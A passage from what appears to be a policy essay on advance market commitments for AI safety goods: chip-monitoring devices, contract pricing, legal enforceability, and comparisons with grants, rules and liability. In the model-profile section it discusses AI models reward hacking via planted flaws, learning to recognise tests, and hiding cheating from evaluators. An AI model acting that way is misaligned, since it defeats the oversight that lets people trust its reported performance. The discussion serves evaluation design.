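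Tests can also fail good products. If inspectors using Kimpson's method forgot to record an idle chip, the monitor would raise alarms almost continuously whenever an honest operator's chips were idle. The supplier would lose its payment because of the inspectors' mistake.

Sponsors can also cause problems, particularly when they add human judgement to a measurable target. In an earlier contest run by XPRIZE, which organises large public competitions, the organisers changed the rules partway through and many teams left. Several finalists met the objective criteria they were given, but the judges failed them on subjective grounds, and XPRIZE paid no grand prize. XPRIZE's current desalination contest also combines measurable targets with judgement. Finalists must produce a million litres of fresh water a day for a year, and the winner will be the team that does so "most sustainably" at the lowest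 cost. The contest still attracted 143 qualified teams, so some vagueness doesn't deter everyone, but an AI company considering a large investment has more to lose than most contestants.

### Remedies and their limits

If the sponsor keeps the test secret, labs can't train their models on the answers. But labs then find it harder to judge whether they will qualify, which makes the investment riskier. To help them judge this, the sponsor can publish practice tasks and write new ones of the same kind for each official test. Even then, a lab that sees enough practice tasks may train its model to recognise that kind of task.

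The evaluator should be legally independent of the lab. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review its findings before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns that OpenAI could have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on private information. Under an AMC, the government should choose and pay the evaluator. The lab could ask the evaluator to remove trade secrets from the published report but should have no say over the verdict.

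Paying over several years gives the sponsor time to see whether a safeguard works in ordinary use, but it makes the reward less valuable to the supplier, as a reader of Delaney's post pointed out about delayed prizes. If a firm needs a return of 25 per cent a year, five yearly payments of $20 million, starting a year from now, are worth about $54 million to it today. A lab may also replace the subsidised model within months, so the contract has to cover each new version or the safeguard may disappear with the old one.

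The contract can also require repayment if the product fails. This is a useful threat against a rich lab, but a start-up may already have spent the money. The threat of repayment also gives the supplier a reason to hide failures or avoid looking for them. A safer design keeps part of each payment in escrow, releases it unless the evaluator finds a problem, and sets a smaller penalty for failures that the supplier reports itself.

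In a market test, a data centre operator would have no reason to pay for a device that monitors its own chips. The device's real user is another government, which needs to be convinced that the operator is keeping an agreement, so the contract could specify that the supplier is paid only after that government's inspectors accept the device. The inspectors would have good reason to reject a useless device, though they might also reject a good one for political reasons.

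### A hardware profile and a model profile

A profile for the hardware target might read as follows, with invented figures:

> The government will pay a fixed sum for each of the first 20,000 devices that detect training on AI servers meant only to run finished models. The device must raise an alarm within one minute of the start of training, and raise no more than one false alarm a day per 1,000 chips. A public laboratory will take devices from the production line, fit them to at least three current server designs and attempt training 3,000 times, using disguises devised by paid attackers. The device passes if it misses no more than 20 attempts. A supplier may take the test twice a year. The laboratory will make all recordings of permitted work. The government will pay half the sum on installation and the rest over four years, but will suspend payment if the supplier doesn't fix a newly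 discovered weakness within 90 days.

For a model property, a government might try to buy a model that doesn't cheat:

> The government will pay a developer a fixed sum for each quarter in which the most capable model it sells to the public follows the rules of its tasks. An evaluator that the government chooses and pays will give the model 2,000 new software tasks, each with a planted flaw that would let it score well without doing the work. The model may exploit at most 10 of the flaws, and must complete at least as many tasks honestly as the developer's previous model. The developer must let the evaluator read the model's reasoning, and must not train the model to change how that reasoning looks. The developer must also report serious cheating in ordinary use, and will repay the last year's payments if it conceals any.

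The second test is just as statistically precise. A model that exploits 1 per cent of such flaws would have about a 1 per cent chance of passing. The test also requires models to complete tasks, because otherwise a model could pass by refusing to do anything.

But the model's score is weaker evidence of later behaviour than a device's test result. The laboratory can take a device from the production line, attack it in ways the supplier didn't expect, and repeat the attacks after installation. A dishonest supplier could deliberately design the device to behave differently during a test, but a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone planning it. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was easy to see, and said it could become more worried if later models visibly misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Under the model profile, the government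 would pay for that fall in visible cheating whether the model had become more honest or better at hiding it.

The hardware threshold is demanding, but engineers can measure how close they are to it. One false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours amounts to about 2,700 a day for every 1,000 chips, so a device based on Kimpson's method would have to cut that rate by a factor of about 2,700. The hardware purchase also has higher additionality, since few customers want a device that monitors them, while many already want a model that does its work honestly. A government could reasonably sign the hardware contract once a prototype had come close to the threshold in a trial. It should wait to sign the contract for an honest model until evaluators can tell such a model from one that hides its cheating.

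## Setting the size and terms and making the promise binding

Suppose a government wants a device that verifies what a data centre computes, and already has a reliable way, in its view, to test such a device. In this invented example, a firm must spend $200 million on research now and has a 25 per cent chance of success. The government would pay four years from now, and the firm's investors want a return of 15 per cent a year.

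### How much to promise

At 15 per cent a year, the investors' $200 million has to become about $350 million after four years. But the firm collects nothing in three cases out of four, so a success has to bring in four times as much:

M = R(1 + r)ᵀ / p = 200 × 1.15⁴ / 0.25 ≈ $1.4 billion.

R is the cost of the research, r the yearly return, T the number of years until payment and p the chance of success. M is the firm's total margin, the amount it receives beyond the cost of making the devices. For 100,000 devices, the margin is $14,000 each. If a device costs $3,000 to make, the government has to offer $17,000 for each one.

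The answer depends heavily on p, the chance of success, which nobody knows well. The margin has to be $3.5 billion if p is 10 per cent, but only $700 million if it is 50 per cent. Time matters less, since an extra year of waiting adds 15 per cent, or about $210 million. The formula also holds only if the contract fixes the price. If the firm has to bargain later and expects to keep half the margin, as in Kremer and colleagues' model of hold-up, the margin has to be $2.8 billion.

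A government could instead base the reward on what companies earn from a typical product. Navarro describes a 2007 estimate by Ernst Berndt and colleagues, who matched the reward for a new vaccine to the sales of recently launched medicines, adjusted for lower marketing costs, and got about $3.1 billion in present value. This method doesn't require guessing each project's odds, but it needs comparable products, and verification devices have none. Matching what a frontier lab earns from a new model would pay far too much for monitoring hardware.

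If the government has little idea how large an offer firms need, it can start low and raise the offer every six months until a firm signs up. This works badly when only one or two firms could do the work, because each gains by waiting for the next increase. An offer that is too low attracts questions but no research spending. If a dozen firms sign in the first month, the offer is probably too high, or the device is easier to build than the government thought.

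This assumes that firms believe the promise. If they think there is a 30 per cent chance that the government won't pay, they expect to collect in only 17.5 per cent of cases, and the margin has to rise to about $2 billion, or $20,000 a device. A government that always meant to pay gets nothing for the extra $600 million. Since the research succeeds a quarter of the time, the doubt costs the government $150 million on average. It could spend nearly that much on making the promise more credible and still save money.

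### One winner or several

Now suppose a second firm has the same costs and the same odds, and that the two would split the sales if both succeeded. When one firm succeeds, there is a 25 per cent chance that it has to share, so it expects 87.5 per cent of the margin. The total therefore has to rise to $1.6 billion. With N such firms, the formula becomes

M = N × R(1 + r)ᵀ / (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ).

This holds if the firms' chances of success are independent, for example because one device measures power use and another records network traffic. If all the firms rely on the same idea, they may succeed or fail together, and each extra firm then adds another $1.4 billion.

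| Firms | Margin needed, independent chances | Chance that at least one succeeds | Margin needed if all succeed or fail together |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | $1.4 billion | 25% | $1.4 billion |
| 2 | $1.6 billion | 44% | $2.8 billion |
| 3 | $1.8 billion | 58% | $4.2 billion |
| 4 | $2.0 billion | 68% | $5.6 billion |

If two firms' chances of success are independent, adding the second is good value for a government that badly wants the device. Promising an extra $200 million raises the chance of getting one from 25 to 44 per cent, although the government will also have to pay more often. If both firms rely on the same idea and so succeed or fail together, the government promises twice as much for the same 25 per cent chance. Splitting the money among successful firms gives them some reason to try different methods, because a firm earns the most when it succeeds and its rivals fail.

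A fund between these amounts can leave both firms waiting. At $1.5 billion, either firm would make money if it invested alone, but both would expect to lose money if they both invested. A public register of firms that have signed and begun spending would help each firm decide whether to invest. Without one, several firms may show interest but none may start work.

#### Keeping a share for later suppliers

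Giving the whole order to the first firm that passes the test would encourage speed, but it would leave every data centre with the same device, and anyone who found a flaw in it could exploit the flaw everywhere. The government therefore has good reason to want a second design.

Reserving half the order for a later supplier is expensive, because the first firm could earn only half the total margin and would need that total to be $2.8 billion. The government could promise to release the reserve to the first supplier if nobody else passes within two years. If the first firm thinks it has an even chance of receiving the reserve, the total it needs falls to about $1.9 billion, ignoring the delay. The reserve has failed if no other firm has a working prototype by the time the first device passes, because the government is then holding back money that no competitor is close to earning.

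Berndt and colleagues suggested a superiority clause, under which a later product can share the subsidy only if it is better than the first. They calculated that this would save money, since the first developer would worry less about imitators. For the device, "better" could mean catching shorter bursts of training or raising half as many false alarms. The clause would fail if rivals spent money on trivial improvements that met the definition, or if the first supplier used it to keep out a good competitor. Frequent appeals over which device is better would be an early sign of either problem.

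### Firms that cannot wait for payment

A large chip maker can find $200 million, but a start-up with a better idea may not be able to. Navarro cites Jens Plahte, who concluded from interviews with vaccine companies that the pneumococcal pilot's design didn't suit producers in developing countries.

Project BioShield, the American biodefence programme, began with the same problem. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield* (2011), the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) could originally pay a company only once it had delivered a substantial part of the order. In 2004, HHS awarded the first contract, worth $879 million, to VaxGen for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine within three years. HHS cancelled it in December 2006 after VaxGen missed a milestone. Because payment depended on delivery, HHS lost only about $2 million, which VaxGen had spent on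 security improvements that HHS required, but the government still had no new vaccine.

In 2006 Congress allowed HHS to pay up to half of a contract before delivery, as a firm reached agreed milestones. Suppose that in the example the government pays $100 million after two years for a working prototype, and the firm has an even chance of producing one. The final margin then falls from $1.4 billion to about $1.13 billion. The firm still has to raise the $200 million at the start, but it can offer investors an earlier return. If it still cannot raise the money, the government could instead pay $100 million of the research cost in advance. That would cut the final margin from $1.4 billion to $700 million, but the government would have a three in four chance of losing its $100 million.

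If the government pays for milestones, a firm can profit from reaching them without ever finishing the product. One warning sign is that the firm asks for more intermediate payments while spending little on preparing for production. The government can guard against this by paying only for test results and by keeping total milestone payments below what the firm has spent, so that the firm can't make a profit unless it finishes.

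### After the high-priced sales

The $14,000 margin pays for the research, and the government shouldn't pay for that research again on every later device. The contract could cap the price at $4,000 after the first 100,000 devices and require the supplier to keep selling for ten years. The Center for Global Development's *Model term sheet for Guarantee and Supply Agreement* (2005) includes a similar duty to keep supplying eligible countries. A verification device would also need software repairs and new versions for new servers, which a contract covering only deliveries would leave out.

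If costs rise, the supplier may lose money at the capped price and neglect the work without openly breaking the contract. Repairs would slow soon after the last high-priced sale. To prevent this, the government can link the cap to an index of component costs and hold back part of the earlier margin until the ten years end.

#### Who owns the design and the company

The firm should normally keep the intellectual property, because the prospect of other sales reduces how much the government has to promise. If the firm expects $300 million from other buyers after a success, the government has to offer a margin of only $1.1 billion. A government that insisted on owning the design would have to add the $300 million to its offer.

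The firm can't keep the design entirely secret, because a foreign government won't trust a sealed device it can't inspect. The contract could let inspectors from the countries concerned study the design under a duty of confidence. It could also require the firm to deposit complete manufacturing instructions with a third party, which would release them to another manufacturer if the firm stopped supplying the device. The deposited instructions might not work, so somebody should try to build a device from them before the government pays in full.

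Frontier's carbon removal contract, as published by Bebbington, lets the buyer leave if an owner on a specified list takes control of the supplier. An AI contract needs a similar clause, because a frontier lab could otherwise buy the company that monitors it. The list should be short, because many start-up investors expect to make their money by selling the company and will want a higher return if the government can block most of the likely buyers.

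### Deadlines and AI progress

A promise without an end date ties up money indefinitely, but an early deadline means the government has to offer more. Suppose the offer expires in four years, and the firm thinks that even if it succeeds, it has a 40 per cent chance of finishing too late. Its chance of collecting falls to 15 per cent, and the margin has to rise to $2.3 billion.

Frontier gives a supplier that explains its delay an extra six months to meet the contract's early conditions, and the buyer can allow more time. The supplier can plan around the six months but not around any further extension, because the buyer can refuse it. For the device, an eight-year deadline would leave room for delays, and the offer could lapse after two years if no firm had signed. If firms abandon promising prototypes shortly before the deadline, that suggests the deadline is too early.

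#### When the target becomes cheap

AI tools might make the research much easier before anyone finishes it. Suppose that in two years a new firm can do the work for $50 million with an even chance of success, and collect two years later. It would need a margin of about $132 million, but the original offer would pay it more than ten times that. The firms that started early would also have to share their sales with it. If they foresee this, they may wait for better tools too, in which case the government's offer would delay the device.

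To avoid this, the government could fix each firm's price and minimum share of the order on the day the firm signs, provided the firm shows every year that it is spending on the research. Firms that signed later would get a lower price, based on a new estimate of the cost. The government might then have to pay an early firm $17,000 for a device while a newcomer sold one for $4,000. A government that won't accept this risk will find it hard to get any firm to start now, though critics would call the extra spending a waste. If many firms sign up but report almost no spending, they are probably waiting to start the research.

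#### When the target becomes useless

The device could also become useless. New chips might hide the signals it reads, or developers might train models in ways that look the same as running them. The government would then have to buy 100,000 useless devices if it can't leave the contract, but the firm has very little protection if the government can leave whenever it judges the target obsolete.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the target becomes obsolete before the firm finishes. If the firm gets nothing in that case, it will want a margin of $1.75 billion. If the government agrees to pay the firm a fee of $350 million in that case, which covers the firm's research cost with 15 per cent interest for four years, the margin can stay at $1.4 billion. The government pays the same amount on average either way, but with the fee it has less to gain from calling a useful target obsolete.

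An auditor should limit the cancellation fee to what the firm actually spent, or companies will sign up hoping to be cancelled. The right to cancel should also end when a device passes the test. By then the firm has taken the whole risk of failure, and $350 million would cover only the one successful attempt, not the three failures expected for each success.

Someone outside the purchasing department should make the decision. The Center for Global Development's *Design choices* proposed an independent adjudication committee for vaccines, within a scheme based on ordinary contract law. A committee for AI would need the power to end the purchase and to approve an updated test, because a small change to the device may be enough to keep it useful.

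BioShield's eligibility rules had a similar weakness. HHS could buy countermeasures only against threats that the Department of Homeland Security had formally recognised. A bill introduced in 2014 would have made that department review its list, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* pointed out that removing a threat would exclude some products from the programme. An AI contract should fix the eligible purpose at signing, so that officials can't later withdraw the promise by redefining the risk.

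### From an announcement to a contract

A firm cannot enforce a minister's announcement. A published offer is better, but the sponsor can withdraw it until a firm accepts, and it is often unclear whether a firm accepts by hiring researchers or only by finishing a product. The Center for Global Development rejected a one-sided offer for this reason and proposed a framework agreement, a contract that both sides would sign. Any firm could join, and a firm whose product qualified could then sign a second contract with a guaranteed price and quantity.

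An American government can bind its successors, as it does whenever it sells a bond. The Center for Global Development's *How sponsors can do it* notes that the United States has also given up its immunity from lawsuits over contracts such as advance market commitments. But officials can't promise large future purchases on their own authority, and three parts of American law affect what such a promise is worth.

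#### Spending ahead of Congress

The Antideficiency Act forbids officials from committing the government to a payment before Congress has provided the money, unless another law allows it. A department can make its promise "subject to the availability of appropriations", which keeps the contract legal. But the firm then bears the risk that Congress will not provide the money, so it cannot treat the promise as a guarantee of payment.

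Congress could provide the money in advance. In the example it would have to set aside $1.7 billion ($1.4 billion for the margin and $300 million to manufacture the devices), even though there is a 75 per cent chance that the government will never spend it. The Center for Global Development found that a vaccine commitment wouldn't count towards the deficit until the government bought the vaccine. But it would immediately count against the ceiling that Congress sets for its yearly spending bills, and so compete with programmes that bring immediate benefits. The Center suggested passing the commitment through a committee outside the yearly process, or raising the ceiling once for this purpose.

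#### Contracts that last several years

Civilian agencies can generally sign purchase contracts for up to five years. A firm that expects its first sale in year four would have only about a year of purchases left, so an advance market commitment needs a special law allowing a longer contract. BioShield is a precedent, since it let HHS sign contracts up to eight years before delivery, and up to ten from 2013. The contract also sets a cancellation ceiling, which is the most the supplier can recover if Congress doesn't fund the later years. This ceiling deserves as much attention as the price, because if it covers only factory equipment, the firm's research money is at risk every year.

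#### Cancellation for convenience

Most federal contracts let the government cancel whenever it decides that canceling is in its interest. The supplier can recover the cost of the work it has done and a reasonable profit on that work, but not the profit it expected from future sales.

Paying a firm its costs plus a margin on cancellation suits a contract to build an office, but it would ruin an AMC, where nearly all the reward is profit on future sales. Suppose the government cancels the day after the device passes, and pays the firm its $200 million research cost plus 10 per cent. The firm gets $220 million when it needed $1.4 billion. It might get even less, because a contract that prices only the devices may not cover earlier research.

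An agency can't avoid the clause by leaving it out, because since a 1963 case courts have read it into contracts that omit it. Congress could authorise different terms, under which the government would owe the entire unpaid margin if it cancelled after a successful test. Some agencies can also use "other transactions", agreements to which most procurement rules don't apply.

Congress could instead write the payment itself into law. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed health insurers about $12 billion under a statute that said it "shall pay" them, even though Congress had blocked the money after passing the statute. That is about as strong as a promise from the American government gets, but the insurers had to go to court, and delay makes a payment worth less. To investors who want a return of 15 per cent a year, a dollar that arrives four years late is worth 57 cents.

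### What happened to BioShield's reserved fund

In 2003, Congress provided $5.593 billion for BioShield purchases up to 2013, in an account reserved for countermeasures. This tested whether Congress would leave a large fund alone for ten years. The Congressional Research Service traced where the money went.

| Use | $ millions |
|---|---:|
| Purchase contracts | About 3,300 |
| Development of countermeasures, through another programme | 1,825 |
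| Basic research | 304 |
| Preparation for pandemic flu | 137 |
| Cancelled | 25 |

Congress took back or moved $2.29 billion, or 41 per cent of the BioShield fund. The law creating BioShield had restricted the money to buying countermeasures, but a later Congress can always pass another law. Nearly all the transfers came in 2009 or later. HHS had been signing contracts slowly, at an average of $330 million a year over the decade compared with the $560 million Congress had planned, so the account held a lot of money with no immediate use. An AMC for a distant target would also hold unspent money for years, even if it was working perfectly.

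Most of the transferred money still supported countermeasures, but as push funding. That may have been sensible, given how few products were ready to buy, but it didn't help firms that had invested their own money in the hope of a purchase contract.

Firms with signed contracts did much better, because Congress took only money that HHS hadn't yet committed. By 2014 HHS had signed contracts for 12 countermeasures, including the VaxGen contract that it cancelled. This is a strong reason for governments to sign binding contracts with AI firms before the firms do the research. Congress moved $412 million in 2009 and more in each of the next four years, so a first transfer is a warning that others may follow.

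When the ten years ended, Congress switched to yearly funding. It had authorised up to $2.8 billion for the next five years, an average of $560 million a year, but provided $255 million for the first. It also let the health secretary move up to half of the $2.8 billion to development, so the secretary could have transferred all of the first year's money. Developers told the government that a multi-year fund had made it easier to raise capital and win support from their own managers. But the Congressional Research Service noted that a longer fund gives future Congresses more chances to take money from it for other uses, and that the Defense Department and NASA manage complicated purchases with yearly budgets.

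### Putting the money out of reach

A British department could sign more easily. The Center for Global Development found in 2005 that the aid ministry needed no new law to commit to buying a vaccine. Under the accounting rules of the time, it also wouldn't have to put the promise on its balance sheet or set any money aside. But if the vaccine arrived, the ministry would have to pay for it out of that year's budget by spending less on something else. In the example, a minister who had no part in the promise might have to find $1.7 billion. The Treasury could prevent this by signing the contract itself and agreeing to pay from outside the ministry's budget.

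The donors to the pneumococcal pilot paid through the World Bank. According to Gavi, they paid the Bank on a fixed schedule or when it asked for the money. The Bank held the payments on its own balance sheet, with a matching liability, and paid the money to Gavi under the scheme's terms. It also agreed to cover the shortfall from its own funds if a donor failed to pay, so manufacturers didn't have to judge the reliability of six donors.

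The Bank's role protected the promise if a donor defaulted, but not if the donors agreed to change the plan. In 2020 they did so, moving the last eighth of the fund to COVID-19 vaccines. As with BioShield, only the money already under contract was safe.

A government buying AI devices would need a different guarantor, perhaps a development bank or a group of commercial banks, and would have to pay it for the risk. Even the World Bank is cautious about this kind of risk. When its supporters wanted it to buy medical products before countries had ordered them, the Center for Global Development warned that the Bank could lose money if regulators rejected the products or nobody bought them, and recommended that donors provide guarantees.

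A private foundation could also share the commitment. The Center thought this would make the promise more credible, because a foundation has steadier leadership than a government and can't pass a law to escape its debts. These advantages would apply directly only to the foundation's share, though a government might be more embarrassed to break a promise it had made with a partner.

A legally binding promise matters most when budgets are tight. Total aid from rich countries fell by 23.1 per cent in real terms in 2025, according to Donor Tracker's *Beyond the headline* (2026). IFFIm, a finance body, relies by contrast on long-term pledges to Gavi that donors are legally bound to pay. Gavi's *IFFIm resource guide* explains that IFFIm sells bonds backed by these pledges, so Gavi can spend the money years before the donors pay it. GlobalCapital's *IFFIm begins review of its future as Lay hands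 reins to Baker* (2026) reports that rating agencies give the bonds some of their highest grades.

A government could use lenders in the same way to find out how much firms trust its promise to buy the device. Before announcing the terms, it could ask several banks what they would pay for the right to collect the money once a device had passed the test. If they offered 30 per cent less than they would pay for a government bond due on the same day, their doubts would be roughly as large as those that raise the margin from $1.4 billion to $2 billion. The government could then ask which clause worried them and change it before any firm had to decide whether to invest.

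## Choosing between a purchase commitment, grants, rules and ownership

A purchase contract covers only the product it describes, even if no later government can escape it. A lab could sell the government 100,000 verification devices, collect the full $1.4 billion margin and spend it on training any model it liked. To influence the lab's other decisions, the government needs another instrument, either instead of the purchase commitment or alongside it.

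### The work that nobody pays for

Paying well for one task can make a supplier neglect others. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the example of teachers paid according to test scores, who may spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests don't measure. In the model, people have limited attention, so a higher reward for one task draws attention from the rest. The harder it is to measure the other tasks, the weaker the reward for the measured one should be. Sometimes a fixed wage is best, even when the employer can measure part of the job well.

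Suppose a lab has 60 safety researchers. Each can prevent $3 million of harm a year by improving a safeguard that outsiders can test, or $5 million by looking for dangers that nobody has thought to test for. The lab values both kinds of work equally and has split its staff evenly. If the government then offers $1 million for each researcher's yearly progress on the safeguard, the lab has a reason to move everyone to it. The government would then pay $60 million a year, while the harm prevented would fall from $240 million to $180 million. A real lab would probably move fewer people, because the last few would add little to the safeguard, but the loss would be hard to notice because nobody was measuring the other work.

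Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A government could buy verification devices from an independent hardware company and support the search for unknown dangers with grants. It could also restrict the competing work, since limiting one task encourages effort on the others, much as rewarding them would. For a frontier lab, the main competing work is making its models more capable, which customers already reward heavily. A limit on that work might therefore do more for safety than a modest payment.

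### Whether a large reward speeds up a race

If a government rewards more capable models, labs might hurry and take more risks. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs progressing from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future value of all three, but a lab that reaches the more advanced AI early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

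In the baseline, the labs put half of their computing power into capability research and reach their goal in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe before then. If they followed a common rule that maximised their joint value, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6 per cent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats both figures as illustrative.

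A lab in the model accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk added up over the whole period, by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate. κ measures how much arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of the labs' total potential gain. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 per cent, a κ of 0.075 and a prize worth half of the total, the threshold is 8.25 per cent. Under a common rule it is 0.25 per cent, because no lab gets ahead of the others and together they take the whole danger into account.

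#### Paying for capability

A government reward for the first lab to reach some capability would work much like a larger prize in Gan's model, though the model doesn't include government payments. If the prize tripled, labs in the model would put 95 per cent of their computing power into capability research, the most it allows, and the chance of catastrophe would rise to 81 per cent. If the prize shrank by two-thirds, they would put about 8 per cent into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 per cent.

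An AMC of a realistic size would barely change the prize. If the labs were competing for $1 trillion, another $1 billion would raise the threshold from 8.25 to about 8.254 per cent. The worry is more serious if a government purchase also determines which lab leads the market, since the prize would then include all the private sales that follow.

The effect also depends on who gets the money. By Gan's formula, a reward for every lab that reaches the target, first or last, would slow the race slightly, because each lab would have more to lose in a catastrophe and winning would matter less. Concentrating the reward on the first supplier is a good way to get a distant product invented, but it is the more dangerous design when the product is a more capable model. An early deadline would also reward speed, even if every lab could qualify.

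Attracting more suppliers has a similar drawback. In the model, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53 per cent with two labs to 81 per cent with four, because each additional rival makes every lab race harder. A government should therefore be wary of using an AMC to help another company reach the frontier, although it has good reason to want several makers of a safety device.

#### Paying for safety

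A payment for a safety property doesn't increase the reward for being first, unless a lab can earn it only by releasing a more capable model. But labs may respond to better safety by speeding up capability research. Suppose a purchase leads to a technique that makes safety research 25 per cent more productive at every lab. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent if the labs kept to their old pace. Because delay now prevents less harm, they raise capability research from 50 to 61 per cent of their computing power, and the chance falls only to 66 per cent. For this and larger improvements, the faster pace cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the gain. The payment would still be worth making, since most of the benefit remains.

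Gan chose κ so that racing labs would put half of their computing power into research, so competition's large role is partly an assumption of the model. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, labs would put in more than half even without a contest, because they disregard the danger to one another. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10 per cent. The model's figure should be higher than a general forecast because it assumes that labs go at full speed, but many researchers may still put the risk low enough that the prize matters much less.

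#### What labs do with a subsidy

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled a subsidy that makes computing power cheaper. Each lab divides its computing between performance, which helps it win a race, and safety. Let α be how strongly safety responds to computing spent on it, β the same for performance, and θ how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. If a lab multiplies both kinds of computing by c, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of

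c^(α − θβ).

If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2, doubling both kinds of computing cuts the odds of a safe outcome by 29 per cent. If θ is 0.5 instead, the odds rise by 19 per cent. When the labs are identical, cheaper computing lowers safety whenever θ is greater than α/β.

Jensen and colleagues found that subsidising the more careful lab doesn't reliably improve safety. It is the better choice if that lab thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. If the labs' views differ only somewhat, the subsidy often lowers safety. If the lab is more careful because it expects a disaster to harm it more, it is often better to subsidise its rival. A careless lab that falls behind cuts safety to catch up, and it cuts more than a careful lab would in the same position.

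*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people behaved similarly in a two-player game. In the Jensen model, a large enough subsidy to one lab solves the problem, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can develop safely. This doesn't hold if the lab values speed for its own sake. The economists checked these results by computer for many combinations of parameter values but didn't prove them in general.

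These findings apply most directly to grants of computing power and to capability payments that a lab can spend on its next model. They apply less to an AMC for a safety property, because the lab is paid only after it delivers the safeguard. But if the payment exceeds the safeguard's cost, the lab can spend the difference on computing power, which is another reason not to overpay. A contract that offered cheaper computing in return for a set level of safety would be closer to an AMC, but Jensen and colleagues leave such contracts for later research.

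### Paying for restraint

A government could also pay a lab not to do something, such as train a model above a certain size. But it would then have to know what the lab would have done without the payment, whereas it can inspect a device it buys.

Suppose a lab says it will start a large training run in March, and the government pays it $500 million to wait until September. If the lab's chips wouldn't have arrived until August anyway, the government, which doesn't know the delivery dates, pays for six months of delay and gets only one month. Other labs would also learn to announce ambitious plans to get paid to stop.

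The government could avoid arguing about plans by paying any lab that uses less than, say, 10 per cent of its computing power for capability research. But labs already below that level would collect the money without changing anything, and others might relabel research as work for customers. Inspectors would also have to find chips that a lab had rented elsewhere.

Even real restraint by one lab would achieve only part of what a rule for all labs could. In Gan's model, when one lab slows to the pace the rule would set, its two rivals slow from 50 to 35 per cent of computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is just over a quarter of the reduction the rule would bring.

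Gan's formulas imply a price for restraint, though Gan doesn't give one. A lab that slowed this much alone would arrive about four years after its rivals and lose roughly 21 per cent of its expected value, even though a catastrophe would be less likely. The government would have to pay a lab worth $1 trillion about $210 billion to do so. If the lab slowed to 5 per cent of computing power instead, it would arrive just over a year late and lose about 3 per cent of its value, or $30 billion, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 65 per cent.

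Moderate restraint is therefore much better value in the model, but the price is sensitive to κ. At Gan's figure, a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by only 2.5. A lab that expects the leader to take nearly the whole market would demand a much higher payment. The calculation also leaves out sales during the delay. If the government could bind all three labs to the 5 per cent limit, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 40 per cent and no lab would lose its place, so the government might not have to pay any of them.

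### The alternatives on the same questions

The table compares a purchase commitment with the other instruments.

| Instrument | Who bears the risk | What somebody must measure | What control the state gets | How fast it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase commitment | The supplier, until the product passes | Whether the product meets the target profile | Control over the terms of the purchase | Often takes years, because the product must exist first |
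| Research grant | The state | Spending and progress, but not the final result | Choice of projects and publication terms | Work can start at once |
| Binding rule | Labs pay to comply | Compliance at every lab | Control over whatever the rule covers, at every lab | Slow to pass, then applies to all |
| Liability | Labs up to what they own, and victims beyond that | The harm and its cause | Almost none before an accident | The threat works early, but courts act after the harm |
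| Required insurance | Insurers up to the policy limit | The risk, well enough to set a price | Indirect control, through the terms of cover | Needs a law and a willing insurer |
| Private certification | Labs, and victims who lose the right to sue | Whether the developer meets a standard | Oversight of the certifiers | Needs a law, but standards can then change quickly |
| Public ownership | Taxpayers | Little in advance | Control over every decision an owner can make | Slow to set up, quick to direct afterwards |

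#### Research grants

Grants work best when nobody can write a test for the result. Alignment research is the clearest case, since researchers can't yet agree on what a solution would look like. A fixed payment gives them no reason to neglect the parts of the problem that are hard to measure, which is Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for fixed wages. The government can also require grant holders to publish, so every lab can use a better safety technique. As with any push funding, though, the government has to pick the researchers, and it can't make a lab adopt what they discover.

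#### Binding rules

A rule applies even to labs that don't want the government's money. A lab that adopts a costly safeguard alone loses business, and a purchase commitment would have to make up for that loss. A rule prevents much of the loss because the lab's competitors must adopt the safeguard too. In Gan's model, even a rule that is allowed to delay the technology's arrival by at most 12 months lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 per cent.

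Voluntary agreements don't have the same effect. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls and outside audits. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. Gan concludes that the accord would leave the race between labs unchanged, though the audits might reduce risk by leading the labs to do more safety work.

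A rule, like a purchase commitment, needs a test of whether developers have met it. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, point out that any regulation can be seen as an incomplete contract, so a rule that describes a safeguard badly has the same loopholes as a bad target profile. The mistake also does more harm in a rule, because the rule applies everywhere. Jensen and colleagues cite work by Han and others showing that taxes on unsafe development can suppress useful innovation, while subsidies for safe development don't. They add that countries may regulate too little for fear of falling behind foreign rivals.

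A rule makes most sense when the safeguard already works, someone can check it cheaply, and a lab that adopted it alone would lose business.

#### Liability, insurance and certification

Under liability, a lab has to pay for the harm it causes, so the government doesn't need to specify the safeguard. The lab can choose whatever prevents harm at the lowest cost. This works well for ordinary accidents, where courts can identify the cause and the lab can afford the damages.

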